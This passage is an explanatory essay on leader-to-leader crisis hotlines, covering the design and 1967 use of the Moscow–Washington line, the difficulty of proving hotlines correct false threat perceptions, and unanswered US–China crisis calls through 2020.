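# Leader-to-leader hotlines and direct contact as a check on false or manipulated threat perception

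## What is a leaders' hotline, and why did the first one carry text?

A hotline, or direct communications link, is a dedicated channel that two governments or two militaries keep ready for emergencies. The best known links Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it is still in use. Other pairs of states have since set up their own, including India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and the United States and China. Most of these lines exist so that if one side wrongly believes the other is about to attack, the other can correct that belief before anyone acts on it.

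Whether a message can correct a wrong belief depends on where the belief came from and how many people handle the message along the way.

### Two ways of being wrong about a rival

Threat perception is a leader's belief about what a rival intends and is able to do. A belief that is false without anyone intending it to be is an honest misperception. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a case in which all the telephone and telegraph routes between NORAD, the North American air defense command, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, went dead at once. The routes were supposed to be independent, so this looked like the start of an attack, and B-52 crews across the United States started their engines. A bomber already in the air near Thule, Greenland, then radioed the early-warning station there and reported that nothing had happened. The cause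 was an overheated motor in a Colorado relay station that all the routes ran through.

Manipulated threat perception is a false belief about a rival that someone, or some system, has deliberately created or reinforced. A probable case started the Middle East crisis of 1967. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that on 12 May the Soviet Politburo gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border, and expected President Nasser to respond. Two days later he evicted the UN troops from Sinai. Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran on 23 May, and Israel went to war on 5 June. The case is only probable because historians still disagree about whether Moscow wanted peace throughout, a useful crisis, or outright war, and Simon and Simon doubt that the archives will ever settle the question.

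The difference matters for a hotline. One radio call could establish the truth about the overheated motor, and nobody had any reason to obstruct it. But whoever plants a false belief can answer each denial with fresh "evidence", and the deceived leader may well trust them more than he trusts his enemy. Nasser, for example, got his false report from the government that armed him. The deceiver can also be the rival itself, since a state that plans a surprise attack wants its victim to feel safe. Miller (2020) points out in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a dishonest government could use the line to encourage that feeling.

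### The path of a message

Between one leader's intention and the other leader's belief there are six steps, and a correction can fail at any of them.

1. The sending leader decides whether to write and what to claim. He may be lying, or he may not know what his own forces have just done. When CIA analysts studied the idea of a leaders' telephone in the CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), they expected that a leader could often offer only general assurances, because he could not explain on the spot the action that had alarmed the other side. He may also want to stay vague. In a crisis, they wrote, there is "a premium on bluffing".
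2. Drafters turn the decision into words. In Washington in 1967 this fell to the presidential aide McGeorge Bundy and to Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, according to the website The Liberty Incident. Simon and Simon infer that most of the Soviet messages that year came out of Politburo deliberation. A text by committee takes longer, and it can end up harder or woollier than the leader intended.
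3. The channel carries the text. It can delay, garble or lose a message, and an outsider may be able to read it or alter it.
4. A translator puts the text into the recipient's language. Faithfulness is the degree to which the result says what the source says, with nothing added, dropped or changed in force. Haste works against it.
5. Advisors judge how urgent the message is, what lies behind it and how much of it the leader needs to see. Bundy and Thompson did this job too, so the men who drafted the American messages also analyzed the Soviet ones. In October 1962 Kennedy's advisors had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev to make sense of.
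6. The receiving leader reads the message, or hears someone read it, and believes it or doesn't. The CIA analysts were gloomy about this step. A country that feared a surprise attack would expect its attacker to profess peace, so it would heavily discount any such assurance.

A hotline speeds up messages between leaders considerably by bypassing embassies and ordinary diplomatic traffic, but it removes very few intermediaries. The messages still pass through drafters, operators, translators and advisors, as well as any software that does part of their work.

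The CIA analysts did see two uses that required less trust from the recipient. First, if a single missile or bomber escaped control, the side that launched it could say so, and the other side would probably believe it, because nobody would start a war with one weapon and a warning. Second, a president who had ambiguous signs of a Soviet attack could tell Khrushchev about them and add that he was therefore putting his bombers in the air. Khrushchev might then call off an attack if he was planning one, and otherwise would probably see the American alert as defensive. In both cases the frightened side goes on alert instead of striking first, and neither side has to trust an enemy's claim to be peaceful. The version of the memorandum that the CIA's Board of National Estimates signed the same month kept the first use but was more guarded about the second, and it added that a government could use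 such messages "to further deception".

### From a magazine letter to the memorandum of 1963

Two private citizens, Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, were the first to push the idea. Simon and Simon date both men's proposals to 1958. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, a US Army War College study, puts both later, with Gorkin's open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev appearing on 20 March 1960 and Schelling taking his idea to the State Department around 1961, while he was working for the Defense Department. The date of the printed letter is firm, but the accounts may not conflict, since either man could have raised the matter privately earlier. Both wanted a telephone line, and Gorkin's letter asked for one that would be open 24 hours a day, with interpreters standing by.

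Officials were less enthusiastic. According to Thacher, people in the State Department disliked the idea of a president talking to the Soviet leader behind their backs, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did recommend that Kennedy propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans never brought it up there. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962, but the Soviets would discuss it only as part of a general disarmament package, and the talks made no progress.

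In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate over Soviet missiles in Cuba through ordinary diplomatic channels, which were far too slow. Time magazine reported the following year that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first settlement offer, a message of about 3,000 words, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the weblog Electrospaces. By the time the White House had written and edited its answer, a second, tougher Soviet message had arrived. Moscow finally announced the withdrawal of the missiles over public radio because that was quicker.

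On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper, "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. Its measures included a direct link between leaders. The American drafters worried that in a crisis one side would misread the other's moves, and that such "erroneous assessments", as Miller quotes them, could bring on a fast and disproportionate response. They wanted the link kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, but declined to list in advance every situation that would qualify. The concern throughout was honest misperception, and the title doesn't mention deception.

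The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, to some surprise in Washington. Negotiators met nineteen times between 6 May and 20 June, the day Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the agreement in Geneva. It was the first arms control agreement between the two countries.

### How the line worked

The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is a few sentences long, and an annex covers the engineering. Each government agreed to be responsible for the link on its own territory, to keep it operating continuously, and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government.

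Messages went over a full-time duplex telegraph circuit, so both sides could send at once and at any hour. The wire ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The operators used a radio circuit through Tangier for coordination and as a backup if the wire failed. Thacher collected press reports of a Danish bulldozer driver who cut the cable, a Finnish farmer who ploughed through it, a Soviet freighter that ran aground and severed it, and a thief who stole twenty feet of it, apparently without knowing what it was.

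The two sides encrypted their messages with one-time tape. Their machines combined each bit of the message, *p*, with a bit *k* from a random tape using "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree. The wire carried only the result, *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*. At the far end, a machine with an identical tape applied the operation again and recovered the message, since *c* ⊕ *k* = *p*. If the tape is truly random, at least as long as the message, kept secret and never reused, an eavesdropper learns nothing from *c* about what the message says. Because the cipher machine was a commercial Norwegian model, sold for about $1,000, neither government had to show the other its own cryptography. Each country made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

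One-time tape protects only a message's secrecy. If someone who controlled the wire flipped a bit of the ciphertext *c*, the same bit of the decoded message would flip, and the cipher itself would not reveal the change.

The handling of language is the part of the design that matters most for misperception. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment in its own alphabet, with Cyrillic machines in the Pentagon and Latin ones in Moscow. The recipient's own staff translate the messages, which is known as receiver-side translation. They always have the verbatim text in the sender's language and can check it if a phrase looks odd or alarming. Had each side translated its own messages before sending them, the recipient would have had no way to tell whether hostile wording was intended or the result of a poor translation.

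The drawback is that the recipient's translators must do all the translating, possibly in the middle of the night. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* describes how the American procedure handles this in stages. The officer on duty, called the Presidential Translator, first makes a sight translation to judge the urgency. If the matter can't wait, he gives the president an oral version over a secure line. If it can wait a little, he sends a rough written translation to the White House. He and State Department translators later prepare a final official version, which is more careful than the one the president received first.

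Operators test the line around the clock, Washington on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. The first American message, on 30 August 1963, was the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter on the keyboard. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) cites a newspaper account from the time that said the American operators could not understand the Russian reply. Later test messages had to be apolitical. The Los Angeles Times (1985) observed that when the Pentagon sent the rules of golf, a game the Soviets did not play, the message tested their translators as well as the equipment.

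### Why text

Gorkin, Schelling, Rusk and the CIA analysts had all been thinking of a telephone, but the negotiators chose the teleprinter, mainly because they feared what two frightened men might do with a live voice line. Time reported that Kennedy thought a few heated words over a telephone could lead to war. Simon and Simon list hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, awkward phrasing and mistranslation among the dangers. On the telephone, a leader has to give some kind of answer at once, and a live interpreter gets only one try. The recipient of a written message can have it translated properly, consult advisors and think before replying, and both sides keep a record of the exact words.

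The first hotline also carried text for a technical reason. In the early 1960s hardly anyone could encrypt speech well enough for conversations between leaders, and a government that could would not have shared the method with its main enemy.

The teleprinters printed 66 words a minute. At that rate, Khrushchev's 3,000-word offer would have taken about 45 minutes to send, whereas Washington took twelve hours to receive and decode it in 1962. A 100-word note would have taken a minute and a half. Text seems a decent compromise, since messages could arrive in minutes and leaders could reply at their own pace. It was less adequate for the emergency people feared most, an accidental launch. Thacher judged that in the minutes after one, the teleprinter could pass little more than a preformatted message.

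Simon and Simon complain instead that the line was too fast. When leaders exchange messages within minutes, they may act before their embassies and diplomats have reported what they know. Exchanging text is slower than talking by telephone, but it is still faster than getting those reports.

The first hotline's American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the red telephone on the president's desk never existed. Two films of 1964, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, showed a president telephoning Moscow about a nuclear attack, and television and campaign advertisements repeated the image. It had some basis, since nearly everyone had proposed a telephone and the US military did own red telephones, which belonged to an internal command network. Even Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, seems to have been unsure where the line ended. When the first Soviet message of the 1967 war came in, he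 discovered that the line did not reach the White House and ordered a connection.

### Upgrades, and lines for people other than leaders

The two governments have modernized the line several times. Under a 1971 agreement, two satellite circuits replaced the cable in January 1978, which made the line less dependent on third countries and less vulnerable to damage from bulldozers and ploughs. A 1984 agreement added facsimile machines, which could send a page in seconds and carry maps and charts. The operators ran both systems for a few years, then switched off the teleprinters in 1988. Since 1 January 2008, messages have gone by email over a dedicated computer network, with a chat function for the operators. The crisis channel remains written, but the presidents also speak by telephone on a separate Direct Voice Link, which seems to date from 1990. They usually schedule those calls in advance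 so that interpreters can be present.

Some hotlines connect leaders, while others connect defense officials or military officers. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* lists leader lines between Moscow and Paris (1966), London (1967) and Beijing (1998), and one between Washington and Beijing (1998). Defense lines, such as the one between China and South Korea and the US–China telephone link of 2008, connect ministries or defense chiefs. Military operations lines connect officers at a lower level, who direct forces day to day. India and Pakistan have one between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), and the United States and Russia set one up to keep their forces in Syria out of each other's way. Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, exchange routine notifications under arms control agreements and leave crises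 to the leaders' line.

The rank of the people on a line limits which false impressions they can correct. An operations officer is likely to know where his units are and can explain a patrol or a burst of gunfire, but he can't speak for his government's intentions. A head of government can speak for those intentions, but he may not know why one of his ships has just changed course.

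## What did the Moscow–Washington line correct when it was used?

Almost everything outsiders know about the line's use comes from one week in June 1967. Between 5 and 10 June, while Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages over it. On the first morning the Americans also used it to repeat a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, which is why some accounts give the total as 20. Moscow began every exchange but one. The messages were short, averaging 99 words for the Soviet texts and 167 for the American ones by Simon and Simon's count. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints the messages alongside American telegrams and memoranda from the same days.

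Two weeks after the war, Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, and Johnson said that their messages had eased the situation. Three episodes from the week of the war bear on whether he was right, and they differ a good deal in how much false belief there was to correct.

### The American carriers

On the first morning of the war, King Hussein of Jordan told foreign ambassadors that his radar had detected 16 aircraft arriving at an Israeli airfield. He said eight had come from a carrier 20 miles off Tel Aviv and eight from another 80 miles out, though the Jordanians could not identify the planes. The State Department replied that no American carriers were nearby, and the Sixth Fleet, the US Navy's force in the Mediterranean, reported that none of its carriers had come within 400 miles of Israel. Officials suggested that the radar had detected Israeli bombers returning home.

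By the next day the Egyptian government was announcing as fact that American carrier planes had attacked Egypt. It broke off relations with the United States for that reason, and Algeria, Syria, Iraq, Sudan and Yemen also broke off relations that day. Johnson thought the charge was obviously invented. He may have been right, but the radar report shows that it could have begun with an honest mistake.

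Johnson complained to Kosygin on 6 June, in the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, that the Soviet press and radio were calling the United States a participant in aggression. He asked Kosygin to correct Cairo's account, "since you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June, and the Sixth Fleet judged that these ships could confirm the carriers were at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel. Kosygin could therefore check Johnson's claim with his own navy.

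According to Simon and Simon, the Soviets asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting against Egypt. The crews said no, and the charge disappeared from Soviet media. When the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow had complained, the deputy foreign minister had told him only that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was official policy. The same complaint seems to have carried more weight when it came from the president.

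However, Simon and Simon also report that Kosygin never believed the charge. If so, the message changed what Soviet newspapers printed but not his view of the threat. He may have wanted to be certain before dropping the story, or needed something to show his colleagues, but nobody outside Moscow knows.

Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the ships had reported, since doing so would have meant giving up a small bargaining advantage. So the Americans kept fighting the charge. Their representative at the Security Council denied it "without any ifs, ands or buts", in a statement recorded in a United Nations document. On 7 June, Johnson wrote to Kosygin that the charge had brought mobs to American embassies and caused a break with seven Arab countries. On 10 June, after Nasser had repeated the charge, Johnson asked Kosygin to say publicly what he knew. Kosygin ignored the request in his next message.

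By then Johnson probably had other reasons to think Moscow knew the truth. On 8 June his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had sent him a secret report on Soviet thinking, and the Jewish Virtual Library reprints a censored summary of it. According to the uncensored parts of the summary, the Soviets were watching American and British forces closely, and aircraft from both countries had stayed out of the fighting.

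The people who most needed the correction were in Cairo and other Arab capitals, which the line did not reach. Johnson had to rely on Kosygin to pass it on, and Kosygin had little reason to embarrass an ally that was losing a war.

### The *Liberty*

On 8 June Israeli planes and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the coast of Sinai. The commander of the Sixth Fleet, who did not yet know who was responsible, ordered armed aircraft from the carriers *America* and *Saratoga* to defend the ship. Egypt had been accusing the United States for two days of bombing it with carrier planes, so anyone who saw these aircraft on radar heading for the Egyptian coast could easily have concluded that they were coming to attack Egypt.

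At 11:17 a.m. Washington time, Johnson wrote to Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error. He said that the *Saratoga* was sending planes solely to investigate, and that he hoped Kosygin would let the right people know. The message reached Moscow seven minutes later. Within about an hour, Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Nasser.

American officials were delighted. Rostow told Johnson that this was one reason the link existed. Rusk said much the same to senators the next day, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1968 record of Thompson's recollections, notes that Thompson, who had helped draft the messages, thought it made a big impression on the Russians. Simon and Simon agree that the Soviet leaders were impressed, but cite only American evidence for this.

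They were right to be pleased, but Johnson's account of the American planes was incomplete and out of date. The fleet commander had authorized the pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship, which goes well beyond investigating. He had also ordered the planes back at 10:40, more than half an hour before the message to Kosygin left Washington. Probably nobody meant to mislead Kosygin. The CIA analysts had foreseen this difficulty in 1961, and it arose even in a message meant to prevent a misunderstanding.

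The Soviet embassy got the news by telephone before it went over the hotline. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, called the Soviet chargé in Washington at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message, and again at 11:00 to say that the Israelis were responsible. Simon and Simon nevertheless find that Kosygin first heard of the incident over the hotline. The hotline presumably saved the time the embassy would have needed to get the news to Moscow and up to the premier.

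There is no sign that anyone in Moscow had misread the planes before the message came, so nobody can show that it changed anyone's belief. The message was a warning against a possible mistake, which may well be the best use of such a line.

### The ultimatum of 10 June

On 9 June Israel launched a ground offensive against Syria, the Arab state that Moscow cared about most. The Security Council had called for a cease-fire, but the fighting continued. The next day the Soviet Union broke off relations with Israel, and about two hours later Kosygin sent Johnson a threat, the first of six messages in three hours and ten minutes.

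| Sent (Washington time) | From | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | Kosygin | If the fighting does not stop in the next few hours, the Soviet Union will act on its own, by military means if necessary, and this may lead to a clash. What is Johnson's view? |
| 9:39 | Johnson | Washington pressed Israel overnight, and the Israelis believe that the firing has now stopped. He hopes that Moscow is pressing Syria. |
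| 9:44 | Kosygin | The firing has not stopped. Moscow is in constant contact with Damascus, and Israel is attacking towards the city. |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Israel denies any advance on Damascus and regards the cease-fire as in effect. Can Kosygin confirm that he has pressed the Syrians? |
| 11:31 | Kosygin | He has just had Damascus contacted. Israeli troops are still attacking near the town of Kuneitra. |
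| 11:58 | Johnson | The fighting now appears to be ending. |

Each side had a belief that the other might correct. The Soviets said that Israel was advancing on Damascus, and Thompson worried that they might suspect Washington of wanting to bring down the Syrian government. The Americans had to decide whether Kosygin meant what he said. After confirming that the Russian text mentioned military action, Johnson's advisors debated whether Moscow was testing them and whether a polite answer would look like backing down. Johnson chose a calm reply without a counter-threat.

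Johnson's most important reassurance, that Israel was not going to Damascus, turned out to be true, but it came after one that was apparently false. He had passed on Israel's belief that the firing had stopped, and five minutes later Kosygin, who had his own source in Damascus, contradicted him. Many in the White House Situation Room suspected that Kosygin was right. At ten o'clock Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that the assurance had better be correct, or American credibility with the Russians would suffer. Kosygin's account was also overstated. By 11:31 his "offensive towards Damascus" had become fighting around Kuneitra. The line put the two leaders in touch within minutes, but each was vouching for what an ally had told him about the fighting.

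The tension eased when outside news arrived. Americans watching the Security Council on television learned that Israel had agreed to accept any cease-fire arrangements the UN general on the scene proposed. McGeorge Bundy included this in the 10:58 message. Miller points out that the Israelis had also finished taking the Golan Heights and were ready to stop.

Johnson credited his navy. During the meeting McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and the CIA director, Richard Helms, said that Soviet submarines would report the move to Moscow at once. Johnson told McNamara to go ahead, according to Helms's account, recorded by Saunders in *Memorandum for the Record* (1968). Five weeks later Johnson told Arthur Goldberg, his ambassador to the UN, that he had spoken softly to Kosygin and moved the ships up close, "and they understood that". The historian KC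 Johnson transcribes the conversation in *LBJ and Arthur Goldberg, 15 July 1967*.

The timing doesn't support Johnson's version. The Joint Chiefs' written order went out at 11:22, nine minutes before Kosygin's last message, and told the ships to proceed at moderate speed. McNamara had telephoned his instructions first, so some ships may have turned a little sooner. But Simon and Simon side with historians who think the orders came too late to matter, which seems more likely. Even so, the messages didn't necessarily end the crisis, and may only have kept Johnson and Kosygin talking while the Israelis finished.

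### Silence, haste and pressure

The false Soviet report that set off the crisis was beyond the hotline's reach from the start, since Moscow had planted it in Cairo.

Even so, the two superpowers had plenty to discuss in the three weeks before the war, but they used other channels instead of the line. On 24 May, Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, warned the American official Raymond Garthoff that the Soviet Union would enter the fighting if the United States did. Kosygin sent Johnson a threatening letter through the embassies on 27 May, and Johnson wrote back the next day proposing that they act in parallel. Johnson got no answer, and a faster channel would not have helped while the Soviets preferred not to reply.

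The first hotline message of the war is also puzzling. When it arrived on the morning of 5 June, the Soviets wanted to know whether Johnson was standing by the machine. McNamara telephoned to tell him, and when Johnson asked what the Soviets would want to do next, McNamara replied, "I don't know." In the message, the Soviets said little more than that the great powers should end the fighting and that Washington should influence Israel.

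Simon and Simon suspect that the Politburo had prepared Kosygin's message before the war started, to buy time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the terminal beforehand and asked how it worked, saying he might need it soon. His message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon admit that Moscow may not have known this. If their suspicion is right, the first serious use of the line was an attempt to hide Soviet intentions.

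The reply caused a small misunderstanding. The American operators had asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin", so an American message reached the Soviet premier with that greeting. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them, although he himself guessed what had happened.

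A more serious problem was that the rest of the Soviet government couldn't keep up with the line. On 6 June Johnson sent Kosygin an American proposal for a cease-fire and a prompt withdrawal of troops. While Moscow considered it, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed in New York to a cease-fire alone. Shortly afterwards a message arrived in which Kosygin still referred to withdrawal. Simon and Simon think he was redundantly confirming what Fedorenko had agreed. Thompson, who remembered it differently, thought Fedorenko had accepted a text that Kosygin now wanted to get away from. He said the Americans would probably have accepted withdrawal, but decided to take advantage of what had happened in New York.

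Thompson's reading fits the wording of the message better. Kosygin asked for a halt to the fighting "with the withdrawal of troops behind the armistice line", a demand Fedorenko had given up. Moscow had approved Fedorenko's deal, so the confusion was probably inside the Soviet government. A direct line between two leaders is of limited use if one of them does not know his own side's current position.

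Moscow had told Sedov to sound out Garthoff about how the Americans would respond if Soviet forces intervened, but by the time the two met for lunch on 10 June, the leaders had already exchanged their six messages. If the morning had gone badly, the Politburo would have had to decide whether to intervene without Garthoff's answer.

The next known message came four years later, during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, in which Moscow backed India. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, drafted it with his aide Alexander Haig. Kissinger wrote in his memoir, which Miller quotes, that they sent it "to keep up the pressure". In 1979 President Jimmy Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan with what he described as the toughest message of his time in office. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited his troops in. Carter told ABC News that this was obviously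 false, since the president who had supposedly invited them was dead.

These messages were frank, which can be useful in a crisis. If a leader underestimates how strongly a rival will react, a threat can correct that false belief. But the hotline's founders had the opposite error in mind, and a threat can easily create the fear that a reassurance is meant to remove.

### The thin record since then

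Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War but do not list them. Journalists and reference works usually add the Middle East war of 1973, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and the crises in Poland and Lebanon in the early 1980s. They seldom quote a message, and they tend to confuse the hotline with other channels. For example, Brezhnev's alarming letter of October 1973 reached the White House through his ambassador, not the hotline.

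Use continued after 1990, but accounts of the best-known recent case also conflict, in this instance about which channel was used. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration sent Moscow a written warning against interfering with the American election. NBC News described this as a message on the "red phone", but David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* reported that it went through a channel for cyber incidents that belongs to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the secure line between the two presidents was not in use.

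That same week Russia fired a new type of intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Moscow had given it brief notice through the risk reduction channel. That notice is closer to the *Liberty* message than anything the leaders' line is known to have carried since 1967. Early-warning crews were about to see an alarming launch, and the Russians told them about it before they had to guess what it was. The notice was a routine one between duty offices, and the two presidents did not need to write to each other.

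As of 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case since the Cold War of a message on the leaders' line correcting a false fear of attack.

### Why it is hard to prove that hotlines work

A historian trying to show that a message corrected a leader's belief would need to know what the leader thought before and after it arrived, and what else he had learned in between. For June 1967, the American record of this is unusually good and includes the minute at which most of the Soviet messages reached Johnson. There is hardly any such record on the Soviet side. The Politburo recorded its decisions but not the arguments behind them, and Simon and Simon warn that Soviet leaders sometimes wrote documents to justify themselves later. When Simon and Simon published their study in 2017, the June 1967 correspondence was the only set of hotline messages readily available to scholars.

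The participants' accounts are not much help either. Johnson praised the line to Kosygin in June but credited the fleet when he talked to Goldberg in July. He may have believed both, or he may have told each man what suited the occasion. Thompson and Helms gave their accounts of 10 June more than a year later.

On 10 June Kosygin gave Johnson a few hours to reply, and Johnson answered in 51 minutes. Before 1963 a reply through the embassies might have missed the deadline, which is a good argument that the line helped. But without the line Kosygin could not have delivered his ultimatum so quickly. He might have waited, and by noon the fighting was dying down anyway. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse when it carried the ultimatum, but even if he is right, it could still have helped an hour later.

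Counting how many crises ended peacefully would not show whether the line helped. Leaders who write to each other in a crisis usually both want to avoid a war, so such crises would tend to end peacefully with or without a dedicated line. Leaders are also more likely to write when things look bad, which would make the line look less effective. Only eleven episodes are known, most of them poorly documented, so nobody can separate these biases from any effect of the line itself. Christian Ruhl, who reviewed hotlines for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical support for the claim that they work.

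Ruhl's finding is a reason for modesty about hotlines, but it isn't evidence that they fail. Miller defends the Moscow–Washington line as insurance. The line costs very little compared with a war between nuclear powers, so by this argument it is worth having even if there is only a small chance that a message will someday prevent one. The *Liberty* exchange makes that chance plausible, despite its mistakes about the planes.

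## Why have US–China crisis calls gone unanswered?

A hotline can serve as inexpensive insurance only if someone answers it. Washington and Beijing have been setting up crisis channels since 1998, but in most known crises since then, Chinese leaders and officers have refused American calls or taken many hours to respond. The best-known exception came in autumn 2020, when a Chinese general took a call from his American counterpart at a time when China feared an American attack.

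### The channels

Most of the dates below come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Both authors worked on China at the US Institute of Peace, a research body that Congress funded, before it closed.

| Date | Channel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Talks between the two militaries about incidents such as collisions |
| April 1998 | Presidential telephone link | Secure calls between the two leaders |
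| February 2008 | Defense telephone link | Calls between senior defense officials, with video since 2015 |
| 2014 | Two nonbinding memoranda | Advance notice of major military activities, and rules of behavior |
| 2016 | Cyber hotline | Cybercrime and related issues |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Meetings of defense officials |
| November 2025 | Further military channels, announced after a meeting of defense ministers | To "deconflict and de-escalate" |
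| September 2026 | AI-incident channel | Notice of serious incidents involving AI |

Several of these agreements followed a confrontation. Talks on the presidential link began after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. The two sides agreed on the defense telephone link after a year in which China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test and refused to let US Navy ships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. Freeman and McFarland call US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's 2025 announcement a ritual that will probably change little.

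The US–China defense telephone link can be slow. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, one capital has to request a joint call or video conference, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, though officials may talk sooner if both want to. An American defense secretary can't deliver a message over the link until his Chinese counterpart agrees to talk, whereas a message on the Moscow–Washington line arrives without the recipient's agreement.

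David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the link, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and reply, but then "nothing would happen".

### The record from 1999 to 2023

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said it was an accident. A leaders' hotline is supposed to let one side explain an accident that looks like an attack, and the US and Chinese presidents had had one for about a year. But President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended contacts between the two militaries.

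In April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to answer his call. The defense telephone link did not exist yet, so the delay is evidence about how Chinese officials behave in a crisis rather than about any hotline.

The defense telephone link was already in place in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." It took about 24 hours for officials from the two militaries to talk. In 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them. Nobody seems to have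 tried the link that time.

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing also suspended the hotline over the visit, and the two governments did not agree to reopen it until November 2023.

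In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call within hours, but the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, declined. Five days later his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" and had seriously violated international norms. If UA.News is right that Beijing had closed the line for such calls six months earlier, the balloon was only part of the reason for the refusal.

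This is a poor record, but it is less clear how often a call would have corrected a false belief. Clinton had one to correct in 1999, because many people in China thought the Americans had bombed the embassy on purpose. In the dispute over the Pelosi visit, however, each government knew roughly what the other was doing and believed its own actions were within its rights. American officials told Freeman and McFarland that it was like watching "two trains on a collision path". In the balloon incident, Beijing knew what the balloon was and who had shot it down, and there is no sign that it expected an attack to follow. A call from Austin might have calmed tempers, and he might have learned something himself, but Beijing probably had no false fear of war to correct.

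The record also comes almost entirely from Americans. Pentagon officials have an interest in telling reporters about calls that China refused, while a call that went well may stay secret for years. The Chinese have their own example of an unheeded warning. In 1950 Beijing told Washington through intermediaries that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington didn't ask Beijing whether the warnings were serious, and China intervened after American troops crossed.

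### Milley's call in 2020

By the autumn of 2020, relations were very bad. The two governments had traded accusations over COVID-19, China had expelled American journalists, and Washington had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. Some people in Beijing feared an "October surprise", in which President Donald Trump would start a military crisis with China to help himself in the November election.

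Washington learned of this fear partly through Track-2 contacts, which are meetings between people who hold no government office but know people who do. One such forum, formerly called the Sanya Dialogue, brings together retired four-star generals and admirals from both countries. Freeman and McFarland write that Track-2 participants passed the Chinese concerns on to the US defense establishment and deserve part of the credit for what followed. They don't name the forum or the participants.

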